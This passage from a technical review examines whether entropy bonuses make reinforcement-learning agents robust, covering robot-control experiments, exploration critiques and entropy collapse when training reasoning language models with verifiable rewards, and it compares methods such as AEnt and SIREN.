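Ashlag and colleagues then repeated the puck experiment using PPO, with 25 seeds and 200 test episodes per policy. They counted an episode as a success if the puck finished within 0.1 units of the goal. State entropy again did substantially better than the alternatives. Robustness rose with the temperature of the state-entropy term and then levelled off.

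The state-entropy bonus in this experiment covered only the puck's position on the table, so it rewarded the agent for varying what the wall would later block. A bonus for varying the arm's position might have produced many arm movements that all pushed the puck along the same line. A designer who doesn't know what will fail may not know which part of the state the bonus should cover.

The state-entropy agents also had a policy-entropy term, so either term could have made them robust. To separate the two, the researchers trained a policy with both terms, then for another 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell significantly, but its return, state entropy and success with the wall stayed about the same. Training without policy entropy from the start was unstable. In this task, then, policy entropy mainly helped the agent learn, and the variety of routes made it robust.

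### How many runs state entropy needs

Each estimate of state entropy needs a group of runs, called rollouts, and the benefit depended on the group's size. Ashlag and colleagues kept the training batch at 32 rollouts and divided it into smaller or larger groups, retuning the temperature each time. With four rollouts per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. Performance without the wall hardly changed, so testing only the original task would not reveal the loss of robustness.

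They offer a statistical explanation and a behavioural one. The statistical explanation is that the error of the state-entropy estimate shrinks as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of rollouts and D is the number of dimensions in the measured state, while the errors for return and policy entropy shrink as n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts for return or policy entropy, but 1,024 times as many for the entropy of a ten-dimensional state. This explanation is weak for the puck experiment because the puck's position has only two dimensions, which makes the two rates equal.

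The behavioural explanation depends on what the agent gains by varying its route. In one example, the grid is two cells high and six wide, with the start and goal in the two top corners. If each entropy estimate uses a single rollout, the direct path through six cells has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, and a path that zigzags through all 12 cells has an entropy of ln 12, or 2.48. The agent therefore maximises the estimate by zigzagging every time. Switching routes between rollouts does not raise the estimate, because each estimate covers only one route. The entropy term then produces a longer path that is just as easy to block.

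### Why the two puck experiments differ

Eysenbach and Levine report that a policy-entropy agent often gets past the wall, but Ashlag and colleagues use nearly the same task to illustrate the weakness of such agents. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Eysenbach and Levine | Ashlag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | Three 3 cm blocks, corner to corner | Same size, about 20 cm away and at right angles to the other |
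| Algorithm | SAC | PPO with a network that has memory |
| Temperature for policy entropy | 0.01 | Highest that cost less than 5% of normal performance |
| Compared with | Almost no bonus | No entropy term, and state entropy |
| Training seeds | Not given | 25 |
| Test episodes | 100 | 200 per policy |

The walls are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Both lie roughly across the middle of the direct route, so their different directions imply that the puck started from different places. One starting position may have left more room to go round the wall than the other.

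The algorithms are a more likely cause. SAC, unlike PPO in its usual form, gives the agent a reason to seek positions from which many pushes work. SAC also learns how much to vary its actions in each state, while PPO implementations commonly use the same amount of variation in every state. Getting the puck close to its goal requires precise pushes at the end, so using one amount throughout would also limit variation at the start.

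The rule for choosing the temperature may matter just as much. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only at relatively high temperatures. Ashlag and colleagues limited the loss on the original task to 5%. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of entropy fair, but it may have kept the routes close together. With a higher limit, policy entropy might have produced more robustness.

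The two papers also use different standards of success. An agent that got past the wall in 40% of episodes would look good beside one that never did and poor beside one that did so in 80%. The results are therefore compatible. Policy entropy can help an agent get past an obstacle, and state entropy can help more. Separating these causes would require comparing SAC and PPO on the same wall, with each kind of entropy and the same loss of reward, which neither paper does.

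### Moved targets, sudden pushes and changed masses

Eysenbach and Levine ran several other tests in which no action or route was blocked. In one, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. They ran 100 episodes of 151 steps for each temperature and displacement. Every agent did well when the puck was not moved, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with larger displacements.

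Displacing the puck tests something different from blocking the way with a wall, because the agent can see the puck's new position and choose its next push accordingly. It doesn't need a second choice of action for the old position. A more random agent had probably met a wider range of puck positions during training, so it was better prepared for an unusual one.

In another task, the robot had to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers used a search algorithm to find the most harmful shift of the hole for each policy. With small shifts, agents with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the agent with the bonus succeeded, and neither did with larger shifts. Testing each policy on its worst case is demanding, but the bonus helped only in a narrow range of shifts.

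A third task was to press a button on a box. Eysenbach and Levine describe moving the box towards or away from the robot, but according to their appendix they changed only the observations, so the robot saw the button in the wrong place. The test therefore measures robustness to false information about the target. The agent with the bonus did better and used a variety of arm positions to press the button. They averaged the results over only ten episodes.

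The temperature was 10 in the button task and 0.01 in the puck task. Both count as high in this paper, so neither is a useful default for another task.

The researchers also compared SAC with the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, which train against an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. They changed the masses of three simulated robots that run, walk or hop, using five seeds and 30 test episodes for each policy. SAC at a high temperature was at least competitive with the action-robust methods and is simpler to use.

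SAC is also newer than DDPG, the algorithm that the robust methods build on, so something other than the entropy bonus might explain its results. Eysenbach and Levine checked this by giving the older methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. None of these changes helped much, except that one method with a larger network did best on the hopping robot when its mass was much greater than in training. They also ran SAC at a temperature of 0.0001, which is a more direct check because it keeps the rest of the algorithm the same. Only the high-temperature version matched the robust methods.

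Their test of changed rewards is much less informative. They scored each policy on four control tasks, with five seeds and a temperature of 0.2, using the worst-case reward from their theorem, r − log π(a|s). On average, this equals the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy. The maximum-entropy agent had trained to maximise the same sum with a different weight on the entropy, so its success is weak evidence of how it would cope with a different fault.

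A small experiment in their appendix is more useful for a designer who can list the possible faults. Each of ten problems had five actions and five possible reward functions. The method searched for a new reward, low enough to be safe under all five possibilities, and trained a maximum-entropy policy on it. On average, the policy's worst-case reward was 91% of the best achievable, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random and 56% for a policy that maximised the lowest possible reward for each action. The designer could treat each jammed action as one of the possible reward functions, but this means planning for the faults in advance, which the ordinary entropy bonus alone doesn't do.

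### When something disturbs the chosen action

Tests that interfere with the action itself are the most similar to a silent failure. Massiani and colleagues ran one such test by adding noise to their agents' actions, but the noise varied randomly at every step, so no particular action stopped working.

*DR-SAC* (2025) presents a version of SAC that learns from a fixed dataset and aims to do well under the worst of a range of possible dynamics. In one test, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a random action replaces its chosen one with a set probability. The new method consistently earned a higher average reward over 50 episodes than RFQI, an earlier robust method, especially when fewer than half the actions were random.

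The paper's main aim is to improve on plain SAC under common disturbances, so the researchers don't consider the ordinary entropy bonus sufficient protection. The test also has little bearing on the value of a second choice, because random replacement gives the agent no reason to choose anything but its most valuable action. The same is true of the probabilistic problem that Tessler and colleagues studied.

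*ARB4WM* (2026), a more recent benchmark, treats randomness as a weakness. It tests continuous-control agents that use a world model, a learned simulator of their environment. One of its attacks searches for disturbances that make the agent's policy as random as possible. The designers reason that even a small increase in randomness can add up to unstable movements, missed contacts or inaccurate reaching.

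For a Gaussian policy, this attack calculates entropy from the predicted spread of the actions. A change in spread would not affect an agent that always takes the mean action, though the same disturbance might also shift the mean. It does directly affect an agent that samples its actions to keep alternatives available. The attack doesn't block any action, so it tests the harm from randomness but not whether randomness helps when an action is unavailable.

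### Noise in what the agent observes

When observations are noisy, every action still works, but the agent has less accurate information about its situation. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of this noise on two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. One is the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simple model of moving air. The other is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular waves, such as those in a flame front.

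They trained PPO at five temperatures, including zero, with ten independent models at each. The agents trained on accurate observations, and the researchers added Gaussian noise at three strengths in the tests. They measured the effect as

(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise

For the Lorenz system, this relative loss tended to fall as the temperature rose. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it fell up to an intermediate temperature and then rose again, particularly at the highest temperature. More entropy therefore doesn't always make an agent more robust, even when the algorithm and the type of noise stay the same.

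Relative loss can make a worse policy look more robust. If noise raises one policy's cost from 10 to 15, its relative loss is 50%. If noise raises another's from 20 to 26, its relative loss is only 30%, although its cost is higher both with and without noise. A designer would need to see the costs as well as the ratio.

The entropy bonus fell to zero after the first quarter of training, so all the agents pursued the same objective for most of the training. The early bonus must have led them to different solutions. To see how the networks differed, the researchers multiplied together the norms of each network's layers, which measure how large the layers' weights are. This product limits how much the average action can change when the observation changes slightly. As the temperature increased, the product fell for Lorenz, and fell and then rose for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, as the relative loss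 did. A smoother response to observations may therefore explain the robustness to noise.

Their second measure, the trace of the Fisher information, is harder to interpret. It describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in the network's weights. Very high values tended to be more common in less robust policies. For a Gaussian policy, however, the trace is inversely proportional to the variance of the actions, so doubling the standard deviation divides it by four even if the average action stays the same. A low value may therefore partly reflect more random actions rather than a smoother network.

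A smoother response helps when every observation is slightly wrong, but it doesn't give the agent an alternative action. It might even hurt when a small change in the observation, such as a warning light that means a road is closed, requires the agent to do something quite different.

### The missing test

The original argument has mostly been repeated without a direct test. *Tsallis Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) repeats the claim that policies with several good actions are robust to unexpected changes, citing Haarnoja and colleagues. Its abstract mentions tests of exploration and of performance on simulated robots, but none of robustness. Eysenbach and Levine cite the paper among those that had expressed the intuition without proving it.

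None of the robustness experiments removes a trained agent's preferred action, tells the agent that the action is unavailable, and measures how much reward it loses. The three papers that first made the argument, beginning with Lee and colleagues in 2017, don't include such an experiment either. Boutilier and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues did make actions unavailable, but they trained their agents under those same restrictions and without an entropy bonus. The experiments with walls use an entropy bonus, but the walls block a location and leave every action available.

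The test would be easy to run in a video game with a short list of actions. Researchers could train agents with the same algorithm at several temperatures, including zero. At chosen moments during testing, they would mask each agent's most preferred action and let the agent choose among the rest. They would compare the loss of reward with that of two other agents. One would take the remaining action with the highest learned value, to show whether randomness adds anything to a stored ranking of actions. The other would train with the action already unavailable, to show how much of the loss was avoidable.

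The same agents should also face a block that they don't know about, and one that lasts for the rest of the episode.

Such tests would also help show how accurate the learned values of the alternatives are, which can't be determined by calculation. An agent with an entropy bonus tries its second choice more often, so it may learn that action's value better. The bonus could then help with announced blocks even if the agent stops choosing at random after training.

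## Exploration during training and robustness in use

In most of these robustness experiments, the agent with the entropy bonus encountered more situations during training than the agent it is compared with, and it may also act more randomly in the test. Either difference could explain why it copes better. This matters if the agent will be run greedily, because only the benefit of wider experience would then remain.

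### A four-way comparison

Researchers could separate the two effects by training agents with and without the bonus, then testing each agent twice, once sampling its actions and once always taking its most probable action.

| | Tested greedily | Tested by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the bonus | Neither effect | Randomness in use |
| Trained with the bonus | Wider experience | Both effects |

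Researchers can measure the benefit of training with the bonus by comparing the two greedy tests, and the benefit of random choice by comparing the two tests of the agent trained with the bonus. An agent trained without a bonus often ends up almost deterministic, so sampling its actions, as in the top-right test, hardly changes its behaviour. For that test, the researchers would have to raise the agent's temperature or add noise to its actions until its choices were as random as the other agent's.

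The result should depend on whether the agent is told that an action is unavailable. When it isn't told, both greedy agents keep repeating the failed action, however accurately they have learned the values of the alternatives. When it is told, wider experience during training helps if it makes those values more accurate, and sampling can only lower the expected reward.

Several studies run part of this comparison. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues trained Gaussian policies with different fixed standard deviations on three simulated robots, then tested them all with the noise switched off. On Hopper and Walker, policies trained with more noise ended with two to eight times the reward of those trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. On HalfCheetah, all the policies ended with similar rewards. Because the tests had no noise,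 random choice during testing can't explain the gains. But Ahmed and colleagues set the noise directly instead of using an entropy bonus, and they did not disturb the robots after training.

Massiani and colleagues disturbed their robots and tested them greedily, so the robustness they found must come from training. Eysenbach and Levine tested added noise against the L-shaped wall, which covers the top-right case. Their result suggests that randomness in use can't fully replace training with the bonus. Gross and Spieker compared sampled and greedy runs of the same policies but did not vary the bonus. None of these four studies combines all four tests with an action that stops working.

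Researchers often evaluate SAC with its mean action, as in the 2018 paper that introduced the algorithm. This removes any benefit from random choice, so even a good score doesn't show whether sampling helps when an action fails. The mean can also be a poor choice for policies with several peaks, such as the mixtures that He and colleagues studied. For example, if a robot is equally likely to pass a pillar on the left or the right, its mean action steers it into the pillar.

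### How a bonus delays commitment

A policy-gradient agent can settle on a mediocre action before it has properly tried a better one. With a softmax policy, ordinary training changes an action's score at the rate

π(a) · (Q(a) − average Q)

so an action that has become improbable recovers slowly even if it is the best. The entropy term replaces each Q(a) with Q(a) − α log π(a), which is larger for improbable actions. Suppose a policy gives 99.9% of the probability to an action worth 0.8 and 0.1% to one worth 1. At α = 0.1, the entropy term makes the better action's score rise about 4.5 times as fast. The bonus also makes it less likely that the policy becomes so lopsided in the first place.

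Ahmed and colleagues found that entropy can help even when the agent has nothing left to discover. Their agent started in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so there was no sampling error. About 25% of the random starting policies still learned to go to the smaller reward. When the researchers added an entropy term and gradually reduced it during training, none did.

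They attribute this to the shape of the objective. The objective is almost flat near the policy that always heads for the smaller reward, and a valley of worse policies separates that policy from the best one. With the entropy term, many small changes to the inferior policy improve the objective, so training can move away from that policy. In some cases, the valley also disappears along the straight line between the two policies.

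The robot experiments gave similar evidence. On Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) was ten times larger when the policy's standard deviation was 1 than when it was 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a smoother objective, which makes larger steps safe. They found no such smoothing on HalfCheetah, so the effect depends on the task.

### Exploration without direction

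An entropy bonus makes an agent try more actions, but doesn't direct it to the actions it knows least about. Suppose the agent in the running example wrongly values a₂ at 0.5 instead of 0.95. A softmax policy at α = 0.1 still tries a₂ about once in 150 visits, so the agent can soon correct the mistake. If the estimate is 0, the policy tries a₂ only about once in 22,000 visits. These rates are the same whether the estimate comes from one attempt or a thousand, because the softmax formula doesn't include uncertainty.

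*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a simple problem in which this reduces reward. The agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. The first always earns 1. The second either always earns 2 or always loses 2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Each of the others earns 0.999. If enough repetitions remain, the agent should try the second action once, then keep choosing it if it earns 2 and choose the first from then on if it loses 2. In the second case, the try earns 3 less than the first action would have.

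The usual measure here is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best action from the start. The table gives the average regret over the two possibilities.

| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with N |

Thompson sampling draws one of the two possibilities at random, according to the agent's current beliefs, and takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true. It therefore tries the uncertain action half the time until it learns which possibility is true. Soft Q-learning uses the uncertain action's average reward, which is 0, and so ranks it below every other action. With 1,000 actions and α = 0.1, it chooses that action about once in 22 million attempts. Raising the temperature makes the choice more uniform, but even when soft Q-learning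 chooses uniformly, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to try the uncertain action.

K-learning also uses a softmax policy, but the values include a bonus for uncertainty. In this problem, it replaces an action's average reward with

α · ln E[exp(r/α)]

where the average is over the rewards r that the agent considers possible. At α = 0.1, this gives the uncertain action a value of 1.93, and the policy chooses it 92% of the time. In longer problems, a simpler bonus shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. The softmax formula can therefore explore well if the values it uses reflect what the agent doesn't know.

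O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested algorithms on a grid called DeepSea, in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. The agent reaches it only by moving right every time, and each move right carries a small penalty. In a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not, whether it stored its values in tables or used neural networks.

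O'Donoghue and colleagues criticize a framework that Levine (2018) reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine explains that maximum-entropy RL is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the dynamics are deterministic. O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the probabilities in this inference aren't the agent's actual probabilities that each action is best, though they accept that such algorithms can do extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. In a later paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue kept the inference approach but based it on those actual probabilities. They answered the objection by changing the method and didn't defend the plain entropy term.

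An entropy bonus gives an agent that may lose its preferred action plenty of practice with alternatives that already look good. But the agent can still fail to learn that an alternative is excellent if its early estimate of that action's value was low.

### Why entropy collapses in language models

Much of the recent work on entropy terms concerns language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer, usually to a maths or coding problem, and gives a reward if it is correct. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then makes the tokens of the above-average answers more probable.

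Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters without an entropy term. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Entropy then approached zero, and performance levelled off. They found that the two followed a simple curve:

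R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is performance on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b depend on the model and the data. If entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above b − a. The curve fits closely, but it doesn't prove that the loss of entropy causes performance to level off. A model that learns to solve a problem also becomes surer of each step, so entropy would fall as performance rose in any case.

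Cui and colleagues explain the fall with an approximation for a single training step:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(a), change in the score of a)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the scores of probable tokens tend to rise more than those of improbable ones. If one token has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.325. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, while raising the second token's score by 0.1 instead increases it to 0.345. In their experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive because the models' probable tokens tended to belong to correct answers.

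Later papers agree on the general pattern. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, report that tokens whose updates lower entropy consistently outweigh those whose updates raise it, and they rescale the two groups of updates to restore the balance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. According to a theorem in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), training on answers the model samples at a temperature above 1 tends to raise entropy, while sampling them below 1 tends to lower it.

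### What a plain entropy bonus did

The obvious remedy is to add the usual entropy bonus, but it has helped little. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a limit on the reward that such a bonus can cost. For answers of T tokens, part of the limit is

λ · (T · ln|A| − ln M)

where λ is the weight of the bonus, |A| is the size of the vocabulary and M is the number of best answers. This resembles the limit that Lee and colleagues and Nachum and colleagues gave, but it is lower when many answers are equally good. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, 1,000 tokens per answer, one best answer and λ = 0.002, it is about 23, although a correct answer earns only 1. A limit this loose can't show that the bonus does harm. It does show that theory offers little protection.

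Shen also built an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the plain entropy bonus works only within a narrow range of weights. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.001 the entropy stayed under control, but with 0.005 it exploded at step 40. The model's first-token probabilities became nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and its answers turned into nonsense.

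The formula for bad actions gives a rough idea of why such small weights matter. Keeping the chance of an unsuitable token below 1% over 1,000 steps, with 100,000 unsuitable tokens at each step, requires a gap in value of at least 23 times the temperature. If an unsuitable token lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, the temperature can't exceed about 0.004. The real gap varies greatly between tokens, so this estimate is close to Jiang and colleagues' figures partly by luck.

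Jiang and colleagues suggest that the entropy explosion reinforces itself, because one meaningless token makes the model less certain about the next. GRPO probably adds to this. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and only the entropy bonus still changes the model.

*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies training with few examples, also reports that the plain bonus often produces incoherent text. Other methods it tested kept entropy at a moderate level but still scored well below the paper's own method, so moderate entropy isn't enough by itself.

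### Clamped and selective bonuses

Nachum and colleagues had already found that sparse policies improve relative to softmax policies as the vocabulary grows. The newer methods keep the softmax policy but leave unlikely tokens out of the entropy bonus.

Shen's version, AEnt, ignores a fixed share of the least likely tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest and calculates the entropy from those. It also adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically, raising it when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowering it when entropy rises above it. Shen trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the six sets.

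| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with plain bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

The gains are small, and Shen chose each method's best model by its average score on the same tests, which can inflate all the results. On the first model, AEnt reached GRPO's best score in 35 hours of processor time, while GRPO took 57. AEnt took 69 hours to reach its own best score.

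It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from ignoring unlikely tokens. For the first model, AEnt left out a third of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, that lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.5 to 11.1. In a separate test, a fixed weight scored about as well as the adjustable one, but the model trained with it gave longer and more repetitive answers as training went on.

Jiang and colleagues narrow the bonus further. Their method, SIREN, computes entropy over only the likely tokens that nucleus sampling would keep. It applies the entropy term only at the positions where the model is least certain, often at words such as "then" that set the direction of the argument. Finally, it penalises the squared difference between the entropy and its level at the start of training, so raising entropy above that level brings no benefit.

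They compared SIREN with several other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using five sets of maths problems. Their baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The first column below gives the average percentage of correct answers. The second gives the percentage correct when the model answers each question 8 or 32 times and only its most common answer counts.

| Training | Average answer | Most common answer |
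|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 39.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Plain bonus | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| KL-Cov | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |

SIREN's lead is much larger when each problem is scored by the most common answer. Much of that lead comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, where SIREN solved 21 of the 60, compared with 16 for the plain bonus. Luck on a few problems could therefore change the result noticeably.

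Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Clip-Cov excludes some high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, reports that their approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov barely improved on the baseline and Clip-Cov did worse. The two comparisons used different baselines and settings, and Jiang and colleagues tested the smaller model size, for which the gain reported in *Recipe* was also small.

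Other methods use entropy without directly rewarding the model for being uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, which strengthens the training signal at uncertain tokens. The gradient doesn't pass through this term, so the model isn't trained to increase it by becoming less certain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) estimates how each token's update will change the entropy and reweights the tokens accordingly. It reports better results than earlier methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks.

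Researchers do not yet agree on where the entropy term should apply. *PAEC* (2026) criticises the plain bonus because it is not limited to positions where uncertainty is useful, but warns that selective methods may discard useful information from the positions they ignore. Taricco treats findings that rest mainly on recent preprints as emerging observations. This is sensible, since papers that introduce a new method tend to report that it outperforms the others.

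### Variety in answers and blocked actions

The scores above show that controlling entropy during training can modestly improve a model's answers to ordinary questions. None of them comes from a test in which a token, or a way of solving the problem, became unavailable.

These experiments also limit randomness in use. Shen's models generated their test answers at a temperature of 0.6, which turns odds of 9 to 1 between two tokens into about 39 to 1. They sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens, and often from fewer. This cutoff removes nearly all the unlikely tokens that a plain bonus makes more probable, so the improvement in these tests comes mainly from what the model learned in training.

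The results for repeated answers are the closest to a silent failure. Suppose a model can use two methods on a problem, and the one it uses more often doesn't work. If it uses that method 99.9% of the time, 32 independent attempts have only a 3% chance of including the other, compared with 97% if it uses it 90% of the time. A model may not need this randomness if its input includes the failed attempt or an error message, because it can use that information to switch methods.

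A programmer can impose an announced block on a language model with an action mask, and the result then depends on how well the model ranks the remaining actions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a correlation between more severe entropy collapse and poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. Entropy collapse could also make the ranking less reliable, in which case preventing it might help even a model that always chooses its most probable token. However, the correlation doesn't show that collapse causes poor calibration, and calibration doesn't measure whether the model ranks its second and third choices correctly.

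High token entropy may also be a poor indicator of whether a model has another method. A model can begin a step with "thus", "so" or "hence" and then make the same calculation each time. Forbidding one of these words would hardly affect the model, but if it could not make the calculation, it would fail whichever word it began with. Shen suggests grouping similar actions before calculating entropy, which would stop the bonus from rewarding differences in wording alone, but leaves this to future work.
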